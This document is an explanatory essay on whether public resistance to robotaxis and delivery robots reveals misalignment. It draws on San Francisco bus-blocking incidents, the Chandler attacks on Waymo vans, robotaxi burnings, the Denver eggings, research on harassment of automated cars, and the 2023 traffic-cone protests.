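# Public Resistance to Robotaxis and Delivery Robots as a Signal of Misalignment

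## What would it mean for public resistance to reveal misalignment?

Robotaxis are cars that carry paying passengers without a human driver, within a limited area and under certain conditions. Delivery robots are small wheeled machines that carry food or goods along sidewalks, either driving themselves or partly steered by a remote worker. Both operate in public space among people who never ordered them. Some of those people have tried to stop them, through actions ranging from writing to regulators to slashing tires. One view is that this resistance points to a problem with the machines that safety statistics don't show.

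A small case from San Francisco illustrates this view. At about 10:10 p.m. on September 22, 2022, a car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, blocked a bus on O'Farrell Street for roughly 21 minutes. The stop delayed 19 riders. Muni, the city's transit system, then took the bus out of service and sent it back to the yard, which also delayed people waiting further along the route. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs Muni, described the incident in a protest it filed on behalf of the city to oppose a large expansion by Cruise. The filing went to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that licenses robotaxi services. *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023) mentions no collision. SFMTA knew of no legitimate reason for the car to be in the bus lane, and it estimated that the same stop at rush hour could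 have delayed about 3,000 riders.

The commission at that time received no data on stops that blocked traffic lanes. The trip was good when judged by crashes per million miles, because it added miles without a crash.

Stops like this continued after Cruise's cars left the road. During a blackout in December 2025, stalled cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, blocked seven Muni vehicles, one for 41 minutes, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). On July 4, 2026, long lines of Waymos again held up buses in the city, The Frisc reported.

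### The machines, their remote staff and the people around them

Waymo is the clear leader among US robotaxi companies. In early September, the public could ride in its cars in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, it had roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly planned to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). By early December, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and were adding about 4 million a week (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). Tesla and Zoox are also expanding (Hively, 2026, *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*).

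Driverless cars still sometimes need help from people. When a Waymo car's software cannot interpret a scene, it can request information from a remote worker. The software stays in control of the car and treats the answer as one input among several. If the car still does not move, people on the street have to deal with it. According to SFMTA, San Francisco firefighters first try hand signals and, if those fail, talk to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can move it. The City & County of San Francisco had objected to this process years earlier in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), arguing that eye contact, a gesture or a few words with a human driver work much faster.

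The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022) describes delivery robots that carry app orders along sidewalks and crosswalks from restaurants and grocery stores to customers within a small radius. By then, Los Angeles, Washington, Pittsburgh and a number of college campuses already had such programs. Chicago's transportation commissioner wanted to find out whether the robots could replace car trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", that is, without burdening people who had ordered nothing.

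Those people are bystanders, meaning anyone affected by a machine in public space who is not its customer, such as a pedestrian, a bus passenger or a firefighter. A customer chooses the service and can delete the app after a bad ride, but a bystander can't opt out that way. Robotaxis also often drive without a passenger, and everyone they meet on those trips is a bystander. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but its cars were empty for nearly half of their miles there, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

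A company ordinarily learns that its customers are unhappy from ratings and lost sales, but it learns that bystanders are unhappy only if they complain or do something more drastic. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026), grants that the benefits of robotaxis may outweigh the burdens they put on other road users, but insists that somebody has to recognize those burdens first.

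### Resistance, metrics and acceptability

Resistance is any action meant to stop, limit or change a deployment. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) studies comments that San Francisco residents sent to the state commission, using a scale of resistance borrowed from research on information technology. Passive resistance consists of excuses and delay. Active resistance includes arguing against a technology, asking others to intervene and forming coalitions. Aggressive resistance includes strikes, boycotts and sabotage. On this scale, the SFMTA's protest letter is active resistance and slashing a tire is aggressive resistance.

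Nordhoff's scale is an imperfect fit for resistance to robots on public streets. It places acceptance and resistance on one line, from using a technology to not using it. That suits an office worker who ignores new software, but a passenger on a bus stuck behind a robotaxi is not using the robotaxi and so has nothing to give up. The scale also counts a boycott as aggressive, although a boycott involves no physical contact with a machine. A separate term, direct action, is therefore useful for resistance that physically interferes with a machine, whether or not it does damage. Direct action includes acts as different as placing a traffic cone on a robotaxi's hood and setting the car on fire.

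A formal metric is a defined quantity that a company or regulator records to judge a system. A typical one is injury crashes per million miles. Someone has to decide which events to count and which measure of exposure to divide them by (exposure is the amount of activity, such as miles driven). An event outside the definition leaves the number unchanged, however many people it delays. In its 2023 protest, the SFMTA proposed measuring total minutes of blocked lane relative to driverless miles, which would have included the O'Farrell Street stop.

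Acceptance is whether people put up with a technology, and acceptability is whether they have good reason to. Either can occur without the other. Bus riders might tolerate blocked lanes because they don't know whom to call, and a man might throw eggs at a robotaxi he has no good reason to object to. Protests and polls are direct evidence about acceptance. The claim that resistance reveals a fault is about acceptability, so it needs an argument for inferring one from the other. Most of the disagreement over robotaxi protests is about that step.

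### Two senses of misalignment

AI researchers usually use "misalignment" in a narrow sense, to mean that a system pursues an objective its designers did not intend. A robotaxi trained to avoid collisions would be misaligned in this sense if it learned to do so by never leaving the depot.

In disputes over public space, misalignment has a wider sense, a gap between how a deployed system behaves and what the people it affects have good reason to accept, whatever its designers intended. Cruise defended its cars' unplanned stops as an appropriate and safe response to trouble on the road. Engineers call the stopped state a minimal risk condition, a fallback for when the automated system cannot safely continue. If Cruise's defense is right, a car that stops in a traffic lane may be doing just what its designers meant it to do, so it is not misaligned in the narrow sense, but people on a bus stuck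 behind it can still have a fair complaint. The SFMTA also disputed the claim that the stops showed safe driving, arguing that a stop that averts a crash doesn't prove this if the car's own driving created the danger.

A drawback of the wider definition is that somebody has to judge what counts as a good reason. Annoyance alone isn't enough, because then every new thing on the street would count as misaligned. Two fairly solid kinds of reason are a harm that almost anyone would recognize, such as a delayed ambulance, and a breach of a norm that already applies to human drivers, such as driving in the bus lane.

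### Four things an objection may target

People who say they are against robotaxis may be objecting to quite different things, and a software change would satisfy only some of them.

The simplest objection is to how the machine behaves. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Texas officials documented at least 19 incidents in one school year in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, some while students were getting on or off. The cars clearly broke the law, and Waymo recalled its software. Better code would resolve this kind of objection.

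Other objections concern the rules that the developer gave the machine. A car that halts in a live lane whenever it is unsure may be following its instructions perfectly, and the complaint is that those instructions make whoever is behind the car bear the consequences of its uncertainty. More recently, Waymo has faced the opposite criticism. According to MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood*, a software update aimed to make its cars "confidently assertive", and a representative called the new settings necessary for growth in a city as busy as San Francisco. Engineers can make the cars more or less assertive, but they cannot learn from the code how best to balance a rider's time, a pedestrian's comfort and the risk of a crash, and a change that pleases one group may well anger another.

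People may also object to the decision to deploy at all. In December 2022 Cruise, which had permission to run a paid service with 30 cars at night in part of San Francisco, asked to operate across the city at all hours with a fleet that would start at 100 and grow at the company's discretion. One of the SFMTA's objections was that neither the city nor the public would have any say in that growth. Some residents in Nordhoff's study were blunter, using phrases such as "guinea pigs" and "without consent". A software update that improves the driving might make people more willing to consent, but it doesn't replace asking them.

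Finally, an objection may be about who gains and who loses. Nordhoff's commenters included taxi drivers, and the comments repeatedly express fear of lost livelihoods and resentment of technology companies' profits. Better software would make the job losses worse, since a robotaxi that drives well replaces more drivers than one that keeps stalling. But it would reduce some other losses, such as the time city staff spend on calls about stalled cars. Wilkins, citing records that the magazine *Fast Company* obtained, reports that these calls from San Francisco's traffic management center to Waymo have averaged about 20 minutes.

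A single incident can draw all four complaints. On O'Farrell Street, the car entered a lane for no evident reason and may then have followed a rule requiring it to stay put. The state had allowed the service without collecting data on such stops, and bus passengers lost time for the benefit of Cruise riders.

Only the first two targets clearly count as misalignment in the wider sense, because only they concern how the system behaves. A taxi driver's grievance can be entirely just without revealing any fault in the driving. Still, the other two affect how much bad behavior people have reason to accept. A 21-minute delay is harder to justify to riders who had no say in the experiment and get nothing from it.

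### The claim in three premises

The claim that resistance reveals misalignment treats a protest somewhat as a doctor treats a patient's pain, as a reason to look for an injury. It rests on three premises:

1. Resistance has causes.
2. Some of those causes are real harms or broken norms.
3. Formal metrics do not already record them.

The first premise is trivial if read literally, since everything has causes. It is informative only if it means that resistance responds to what the machines and their operators do. Evidence against it would be resistance that stays the same whether the cars behave well or badly, or that comes from a few people with private motives. Some resistance is of the second kind. Stumpf reports that Denver police believe one man is behind at least 30 eggings of Waymo cars, so the number of incidents there is weak evidence of how many residents object. In San Francisco,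 however, reports rose when the cars stalled during the December 2025 blackout. The SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Many of those callers probably just wanted a car moved, so their reports barely count as resistance.

The second premise can be tested by checking the complaints against records kept by someone other than the objectors. If residents said that robotaxis obstruct fire engines but the dispatch logs showed no such cases, the premise would be in doubt. It would also be weaker if human drivers caused the same harm just as often, since the complaint would then be about traffic in general.

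On the first point the evidence favors the objectors. The federal road safety regulator has documented driverless cars blocking ambulances and fire trucks and has demanded urgent fixes, according to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026). Comparisons with human drivers are harder to find. The SFMTA made one in 2023, about a Cruise car that narrowly missed a light rail train and then sat across the tracks for about seven minutes. It said a human driver who made the same mistake would probably have backed up and let the train through. The SFMTA runs trains, so this is a sensible guess, but it isn't a measured rate.

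The third premise fails when, before anyone protests, a regulator already has the relevant facts in enough detail to act on. Low crash rates do not count against the premise. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that reports company data showing far fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers have, alongside a series of disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

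Whether the premise holds also depends on the date and on who can see the data. In 2022 the state commission had no figures on blocked lanes, and the premise clearly held for the O'Farrell Street stop. By early 2026 Waymo was giving the commission detailed reports on its blackout stoppages, but the city could not see them because the company claimed confidentiality. The commission might have learned nothing new from a protest about those stops. San Francisco officials still had to rely on what people phoned in. They had given dispatchers a new category, "Driverless Car Incidents", after complaints about stalled cars multiplied in 2024.

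## Why have people attacked robotaxis, from Chandler to Denver?

Attacks are harder to interpret than letters to a regulator because most attackers leave without explaining themselves. Chandler, near Phoenix, Arizona, is a partial exception. Waymo started testing self-driving vans there in 2017, usually with an employee behind the wheel who could take over, and police recorded at least 21 attacks on the vans in about two years. *The Arizona Republic* revealed the police reports in December 2018. Some attackers had told police why they did it, and one couple later gave their reasons to a journalist. The reasons are mixed, but they are better evidence of motive than we have for most later attacks.

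### Two years of attacks in Chandler

The attacks ranged from shouting to threats with a gun. A January 2019 Arkansas Online story describes a man who came out of a park around noon, slashed a tire on a van waiting at an intersection and disappeared into the neighborhood. Other people threw rocks. One man pulled up beside a van and threatened the employee inside with a piece of PVC pipe, and a woman screamed at another van to get out of her suburb. In the worst case, a man waved a .22-caliber revolver at a van and its test driver. He told police that he "despises" driverless cars and mentioned a pedestrian's death in neighboring Tempe in March 2018. *People Are Attacking Driverless Waymo Vehicles in Tempe, Too* (Stern, 2019) reports that a court gave him a year of supervised probation.

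The car that killed the pedestrian belonged to Uber, which was testing its own system in Tempe. So the gunman's stated reason was about driverless cars in general, not anything a Waymo van had done. Stern also found a police report of a driver trying to force a Waymo off the road in Tempe two days after the Uber crash. The police never found the driver, and the timing may be a coincidence.

Police warned Erik O'Polka in November 2018 after several reports that the driver of his Jeep had tried to run Waymo vans off the road, once by driving head-on at a van until it stopped. He and his wife, Elizabeth, told *The New York Times* that the trouble started when a van nearly hit their 10-year-old son, who was playing in a cul-de-sac. The near miss is known only from their account. Erik said he didn't want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and Elizabeth objected that nobody had asked whether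 they wanted to be part of a "beta test". She also said that her husband "finds it entertaining to brake hard" in front of the vans. Fear for their child, resentment at not being asked and enjoyment all seem to have played a part, but it is hard to say how much each mattered.

Another man, who was very drunk, stood in front of a van one evening in August. He told the officer that he was sick and tired of Waymos driving in his neighborhood. He was complaining about their presence more than about how they drove.

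Concern about jobs was a prominent explanation for the Chandler attacks at the time, but it came mostly from observers. Cuthbertson (2018), in *People are slashing tyres and throwing rocks at self-driving cars in Arizona*, attributed the harassment to frustration with Alphabet and fears about work and road safety. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist at the City University of New York, compared driverless cars to strikebreakers and said that people were "lashing out justifiably". City officials had also heard complaints about job losses. But the attackers in the Arkansas Online story talk about danger and their neighborhood, and none of them mentions work.

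The figure of 21 probably overstates how many people took part. The Drive's *People Rage Against Waymo Self-Driving Cars by Pointing Guns at Them* reports that the Jeep driver allegedly tried to force vans off the road six times, and Stern reports that one elderly man threw rocks on four occasions in September 2017. If the police counted each episode separately, these two men account for nearly half the total. The figure may well understate the number of incidents, however. Cuthbertson relays the *Republic*'s suggestion that many attacks went unreported because Waymo wanted to limit its dealings with the police.

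### Waymo's response and the officials' welcome

In several cases, test drivers told Chandler police that Waymo preferred not to prosecute. Officers wrote that the company was often unwilling to hand over video of the attacks, and in one case an employee told them to get a warrant. A Waymo spokesperson denied that the company was trying to avoid bad publicity, and said it reported the incidents it considered dangerous and had given police photos and videos. KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019) quotes the company calling such incidents "extremely rare".

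To support this, Waymo pointed to the more than 25,000 miles its vans drove daily in Arizona. At that pace, the vans would have covered about 18 million miles in two years, which works out to roughly one recorded attack per 870,000 miles. That rate may be a reasonable estimate of a test driver's risk on a given trip, but it is a poor measure of public feeling, because a company can double its miles without changing any resident's opinion.

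In the drunk man's case, the employee declined to file charges and told police that Waymo would rather stop sending vans to the area. The Drive reports that the company also stopped sending them to other neighborhoods where residents had complained or harassed drivers. People who threatened employees got the same result as people who wrote in, so the policy may have rewarded violence.

Rob Antoniak, chief operating officer of Valley Metro, which helps oversee public transit in the Phoenix area, wrote that Arizona still welcomed autonomous cars with "open arms" and urged people not to let "individual criminals" derail the technology. Waymo said it had found Arizonans "welcoming and excited". Both statements may have been true of most residents, but neither cited a survey or addressed whether the vans had driven badly.

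### What the neighbors said about the driving

The more useful complaints about the driving came from people who hadn't attacked anything. In August 2018, before the attacks became national news, the technology site *The Information* interviewed people who lived or drove near Waymo's Chandler base. More than a dozen called the vans a nuisance and dangerous, and one said "I hate them", according to Silicon Republic's *Alphabet's Waymo responds to local fury at self-driving cars*. One woman said she almost collided with a van that suddenly stopped while trying to turn right. A man admitted that he had illegally driven around the vans at an intersection out of frustration. Waymo replied that its cars were "continually learning".

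Robohub's *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (2018) traces many of the problems to a left turn near the company's offices, where the vans had to cross oncoming traffic without a signal to stop it. The software could not determine when it was safe to go. The Architect's Newspaper adds that test drivers routinely had to take manual control, according to people who spoke to *The Information*. These accounts all draw on the same investigation, so their agreement doesn't corroborate it.

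For *Angry Residents, Abrupt Stops* (2021), Stern obtained every Waymo-related police report from Chandler and Tempe since January 2020, and some describe vans that stopped unexpectedly. On October 8, 2020, a van driving itself along a Chandler boulevard braked for no apparent reason, and a pickup behind it swerved and clipped its back panel. The backup driver told police that the van had displayed a code recommending a stop and then stopped without warning. In January of that year, another van started forward at a green light but halted before the intersection, and an unmarked police car ran into it. The police department cited its own officer. Waymo said that its van had been "taking a cautious approach".

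That citation helps explain how the neighbors could be right about the driving while Waymo's crash record looked good. When one car rear-ends another, police and insurers usually blame the driver behind. Waymo published details of 18 crashes in the Phoenix area from January 2019 to September 2020, and said it was blameless in essentially all of them. The list wouldn't include a resident who braked just in time to avoid hitting a van that had stopped for no reason.

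Researchers have seen the same pattern on a larger scale. *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Liu, 2022) cites one study in which more than 60% of automated-car crashes were rear-end collisions, and another in which conventional cars were hit from behind in 14% of their crashes. The two studies count slightly different things, so the comparison is rough. Liu's explanation is that the automated cars were probably behaving in ways other drivers didn't anticipate, which fits what people in Chandler said.

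None of the attackers described above mentioned a hesitant turn, so the link between these complaints and the violence is plausible but weak. The complaints also can't explain attacks today, because Waymo has since worked to make its cars more assertive. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes a San Francisco resident who dislikes being stuck behind a Waymo that makes a full stop on an empty street, but doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge when a risk is worth taking.

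### Burned cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles

In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to a Waymo and destroyed it during Lunar New Year celebrations. The car had no riders, and the company reported no injuries. The next day, Fortune (2024) could not tell whether the cause was a celebration that had got out of hand or malice toward robotaxis. It noted that the cars had divided the city and that some residents had protested by putting traffic cones on them. This background doesn't establish the crowd's motives, which may have included both hatred of robotaxis and simple enjoyment of the fire.

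The Waymos burned near Los Angeles City Hall in June 2025, during a protest against federal immigration raids, are even weaker evidence about driving. Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear whether protesters had targeted the cars deliberately, since Lime rental scooters were also damaged and the cars may have been in the wrong place as the protest escalated. If the crowd was attacking whatever was in the street, the fires are not evidence of how Waymos treat other road users.

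Both burnings can be explained without any complaint about the driving. An ordinary car usually has an owner nearby, or a driver who can plead with a crowd or get away. An empty robotaxi has neither, so anyone angry at a corporation, or just excited, can damage it without confronting a person. This explanation is also a guess about motive, but it fits the scooters as well as the cars.

San Francisco has also had cases of serial vandalism. The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) charged one person with 17 counts of vandalism against Waymo cars over three days in June 2024. The accused pleaded not guilty. In Latest News Todays' *San Francisco person accused of slashing tires of robotaxis*, the defense lawyer said that the accused needed help, not jail, and criticized prosecutors for acting at the request of a company under federal investigation. The lawyer's criticism isn't evidence that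 the accused had the investigation in mind. A year later, the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) announced four vandalism counts against a man who already had vandalism convictions. The two cases add up to 21 alleged incidents, the same number as in Chandler, but involve only two defendants.

### The Denver eggings

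The eggings in Denver began in September 2026, when Waymo started offering rides there. Each time, someone blocked a car and threw eggs at it. A company investigator reported seven of the 30 or more incidents to the police, who believe the same man was responsible for all seven, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). One suspect may have caused more incidents in under three months than the Chandler police recorded in two years.

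Nobody has established why a man trapped Waymo robotaxis with traffic cones. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, calls his motives hazy but suggests that he could resent driverless cabs. That suspicion is reasonable, because the Toyota Corolla in the police report belongs to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing service that competes with Waymo. He could have borrowed the car, but it makes it more likely that he drives for Lyft, and a Lyft driver has an obvious reason to fear robotaxis.

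But even if he does drive for a living, he may not be attacking the cars because of lost fares. A professional driver meets far more Waymos than most people do, so he has more chances to get stuck behind one or to throw eggs at one for fun. Drivers' unions have openly stated their economic objections to robotaxis, but this man had said nothing publicly by December 3, when Stumpf reported that the police still hadn't identified him.

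Prosecutors at first declined to file charges. A spokesperson said they did not believe a crime had occurred, because the eggs had done no damage. Waymo disagrees, since it had to take cars out of service and spend about $2,000 on cleaning. The prosecutors are still collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to stop the man. *Un homme s'est lancé à la poursuite des Waymo à Denver*, a French-language account, reports that Waymo asked for him to be prosecuted, a marked change from its approach in Chandler.

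### Experiments on why people harass robots

Faulty software can't explain all of the harassment, because people also harass cars that have no self-driving software. For *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020), Moore, Currano and colleagues disguised a conventional car with a fake laser sensor and stickers reading "Driverless Vehicle". The driver hid in a costume that looked like a car seat, and pedestrians generally believed that nobody was at the wheel. Over four years and five studies in three countries, the researchers observed ten cases of "griefing", an online gaming term for deliberately harassing other players. Some of it was playful and some aggressive. Without a count of everyone who met the car, the ten cases don't give a rate, but they show that looking driverless can be enough to attract harassment.

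*Too good to be true (2024)*, a field experiment on whether people accept free gifts from robots, also recorded abuse of the small humanoid robot it used. The researchers saw no abuse when a person ran the stand, but when the robot ran it, 21 people stole cookies and nine touched the robot without permission, eight of them pressing its power button repeatedly. The robot played a message telling people to stop. Two people left quickly when they heard it, but most of the others found it funny and touched the robot more, until the experimenters had to step in.

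It is unlikely that most of these people had a grievance against the robot. They seem to have been playing, testing what it would do and taking advantage of the fact that nobody was guarding it. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of the lack of supervision, because people might have taken just as many cookies from an unattended box.

Peng Liu, a psychologist at Zhejiang University, and his colleagues have run several surveys on aggression between drivers. In the first, 495 drivers in China and 503 in South Korea rated how likely they would be to do 11 aggressive things on the road, such as passing a slow car on the wrong side. Some answered about a human driver and the rest about an automated car. People were more willing to be aggressive toward the automated car, but their intended aggression had little to do with whether they liked the technology.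 The correlation between the two was -0.087 across the whole sample, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. In China alone it was -0.165, which accounts for under 3%.

So a driver who cuts off a robotaxi may have no strong opinion about robotaxis. The driver may do it because mistreating a machine feels less wrong. In *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, Liu, Zhai and Li (2022) showed 956 people a video of a car repeatedly braking hard in front of another, much like what Erik O'Polka did in Chandler. They told some viewers that the car behind was automated and others that a human was driving it. When the questions named the victim, viewers judged the braking more acceptable, less risky and less immoral if the victim was an automated car. The difference disappeared when the questions were only about the braking car.

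Anger at how the cars drive also plays a part. Li, Wang and colleagues asked 622 people how angry they would feel about annoying behavior such as slow driving. People reported more anger when an automated car did it than when a human did, except those who thought of the car as highly capable of planning and acting. The Chandler residents complained about real stops, but they might have forgiven a student driver for the same ones.

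In another survey that Liu summarizes, however, drivers were about as polite to automated cars as to ordinary ones across nine common traffic situations. One explanation Liu offers is that people treat automated cars worse only when the cars are involved in something negative. If so, hostility depends on what the cars do, as the first premise of the misalignment argument requires, though people may react too strongly.

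Most of this research measures what people say they would do in imagined traffic. Liu cites a field experiment by Soni, Reddy and colleagues in which drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car made to look automated, so the effect also appears outside questionnaires. But pulling out in front of a cautious car is much milder than slashing its tires, and the experiments explain minor aggression, such as braking in front of a van for fun, better than they explain the man with the revolver.

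### Who gets hurt

In Chandler and Tempe, the people in danger were mostly Waymo's test drivers. In June 2018, one of them drove to a Tempe police station because a man in another car was following her. She told officers that he had yelled at her, shown her a metal pipe and made a gun shape with his hand. A week later, the same man harassed two more vans in Chandler. Waymo told police that such behavior was making its drivers switch to manual control, but that it did not want to prosecute. Another test driver reported a man who had jumped out and acted as if he would throw a boulder through the window. Stern writes that that driver didn't want to press charges either, and only wanted the incident on record in case it happened to someone else.

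These drivers had little say over the deployment they represented. Rushkoff pointed out that they were also helping to train the software that would replace drivers like them. According to The Drive, they usually called Waymo's dispatch center before the police, who would have preferred a direct call so they could arrive faster. Waymo's employees bore much of the risk, whatever the company's reasons for keeping incidents quiet.

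Taking the driver out of the car removed that risk but created another for passengers. Late one night in May 2026, two people attacked a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina district with a rider, Sherman Watson, in the front passenger seat. Barmann reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) that the car did not move for about ten minutes while the attackers shattered the windshield. Watson could not honk the horn or get customer service to move the car, and he feared for his life. Waymo later refused to give him the video. The police classified the attack as malicious mischief and could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges.

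Anyone who drives head-on at a van to make it stop also risks the lives of everyone else on the street.

### Which attacks are evidence about the cars

An attack is decent evidence about a car's driving when the attacker is reacting to something specific the car did and someone else could check it. In the 2018 Chandler reports, the O'Polkas come closest to meeting both conditions. Their story is that a Waymo van nearly hit their son in a cul-de-sac, and the van's cameras might have recorded it. Erik O'Polka later behaved dangerously, partly for his own amusement, but that has no bearing on whether the near miss happened.

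Stern's later police reports include another case of this kind. After a Waymo turned left in front of two motorcyclists, they blocked a second Waymo in a parking lot and one of them yelled at its backup driver. They confronted the wrong van, but the turn is still worth investigating. Another attack in the same reports would be misleading if counted as a complaint about the software. A man punched a van and broke its mirror while yelling at the driver to slow down. She had already slowed down and was driving manually to get around a dead dog that she thought might have been his.

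The other Chandler attackers with a known motive mostly objected to having the vans in their neighborhood at all. This is evidence of a grievance, though not of bad driving, and the vans being easy targets can't be the whole explanation when a person was sitting at the wheel. Being an easy target explains much more about the burnings in Chinatown and Los Angeles and the serial vandalism in San Francisco. Engineers can find almost nothing in those attacks to fix about how the cars turn, stop or yield. The Denver eggings belong in the same group for now. If a link to Lyft were proven, they would be evidence of a conflict over income, which better driving would not settle.

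The attack on Watson's car also involved no known complaint about its driving, but the attack exposed a fault in how the car behaves. A human driver with a terrified passenger and a breaking windshield would try to leave. The car stayed put for ten minutes, and the passenger had no way to make it move.

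## What did San Francisco's traffic-cone protests get right?

Unlike most people who attack robotaxis, the activists who put traffic cones on them in San Francisco in July 2023 explained why they did it. They received so many interview requests that they took turns answering. They made specific claims about Cruise and Waymo just before a state commission decided on permits for both companies, and by the end of October Cruise had lost its right to run driverless cars. This is a single case, but a rare one in which we can compare what protesters said with what happened next.

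### The dispute before the cones

By 2023, Waymo and Cruise already ran driverless cars in San Francisco. According to a release from the state commission (CPUC, 2023), both could give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour. Cruise could also charge for them at night in some areas, while Waymo could charge only if an employee sat behind the wheel. In December 2022, Waymo, like Cruise, had asked to charge for driverless rides across the city at all hours.

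The decision was mainly about fares, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). VICE's *‘Week of Cone’* at first described it as a vote on larger fleets and later carried a correction. City officials still had reason to treat it as a decision about growth. The permits did not limit fleet size, and the officials argued in SFMTA's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023) that competition would push the companies to expand quickly.

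The fire department had the most serious complaints. In spring 2023, the city told the commission about 18 incidents in which firefighters had documented driverless cars interfering with emergency work. By August 7, when Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson spoke to commissioners, the department had 55 written reports. Cars had blocked the way in or out of fire stations, forced fire engines to go around the block, touched or nearly touched hoses and crews, and driven into emergency scenes.

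Waymo said at the same meeting that when it had to retrieve a car, it took an average of 10 minutes to resolve the case. It counted 58 such cases from January through June, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). Nicholson said a fire can double in size in one minute. Her deputy, Darius Luttropp, added that most firefighters don't carry phones on emergency calls, so they can't easily call the company.

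The incident count got muddled as people repeated it. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the fire department had counted 66 incidents since May 2022. A member of the cone group told the technology blog Disconnect that the cars had blocked first responders 66 times in 2023 alone, which seems to attribute more than a year of incidents to about six months. These totals combine Cruise and Waymo.

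### The Week of Cone

The group, Safe Street Rebel, campaigns anonymously for transit, walking and cycling and against the dominance of cars. Its members had previously blocked cars parked in bike lanes and put up about two dozen homemade signs at hard-to-spot bus stops. During a mass bike ride, a few of them saw a robotaxi stopped with a cone on its hood. They put cones on other robotaxis, and those stopped as well.

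In a video posted in early July 2023, the group told viewers to find a cone, make sure the car was empty and place the cone gently on the hood. It called the campaign the Week of Cone and timed it to lead up to the commission's vote, then due on July 13.

A reporter from Mission Local (2023) followed four protesters on bicycles on the night of July 8, when they stopped one Waymo and two Cruises. Their rules were to put cones only on empty cars, avoid bus stops and leave alone any car in the middle of an intersection. They broke the first rule by accident when they put a cone on a Waymo with dark windows and a passenger they hadn't seen swore at them. On their best night that week they stopped about 10 cars.

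These rules limited the harm but couldn't remove it. A robotaxi with a cone on its hood is stuck in the street until a technician comes, and stuck robotaxis were one of the group's main complaints. Two of the three cars that night stopped in the middle of Steiner Street. SFMTA, which had been objecting to stalled cars for months, said it did not endorse any action that might cause more stalls.

The trick exposed a weakness in the cars. A human driver might also stop for a cone on the hood, but would get out and remove it. Accounts differ on why the trick works. Mission Local reports that the cars treat a cone as a sign of an emergency, while the activists suspected that the cone partly blocked the laser sensors on the roof. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) reports that neither company answered when NPR asked.

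Safe Street Rebel's public demands were about consent and accountability. One member said San Franciscans did not agree to be "unpaid human guinea pigs" for private companies. Another, quoted in KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023), wanted regulators to listen to the people the cars affect. But the group also wanted fewer cars of any kind. "Whoever or whatever is driving," a member told VICE, "a car is still a car." People who believe this would have opposed even a robotaxi that never stalled, so their objection is weak evidence about how the cars drove. Their specific claims are more useful because other people could check them.

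Waymo called the conings vandalism, said the group misunderstood how its cars worked and promised to report interference to the police. Vandalism in California requires defacing, damaging or destroying property. VICE asked how placing a cone on a car qualified, and had received no answer when it published. Cruise said the cones had no significant impact on its service, but warned that blocking its cars could cause congestion. It also pointed to its free rides for late-night workers and the two million meals it had delivered to people short of food. Both companies said their cars were much safer than human drivers and had driven millions of miles without a death or life-threatening injury, but this didn't address the blocked fire engines.

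### The August vote

The commission postponed its decision to August 10, and Safe Street Rebel called the delay a sign that its campaign was working. The group may be right, but the commission used part of the extra time to hold the August 7 meeting on emergency responders, which suggests that the fire department's reports mattered more than the cones.

After hours of public comment, the commission approved both permits by 3 votes to 1. Commissioner John Reynolds gave a narrow reason, that the companies satisfied the commission's rules, and two colleagues said much the same. Those rules dated from 2020 and set no standard for how well the cars had to perform on the street. Reynolds acknowledged that the commission did "not yet have the data" to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but he believed driverless cars could make roads safer. Commissioner Shiroma, who dissented, thought it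 was short-sighted to conclude that the companies had a good safety record, and wanted a better explanation of why incidents kept happening.

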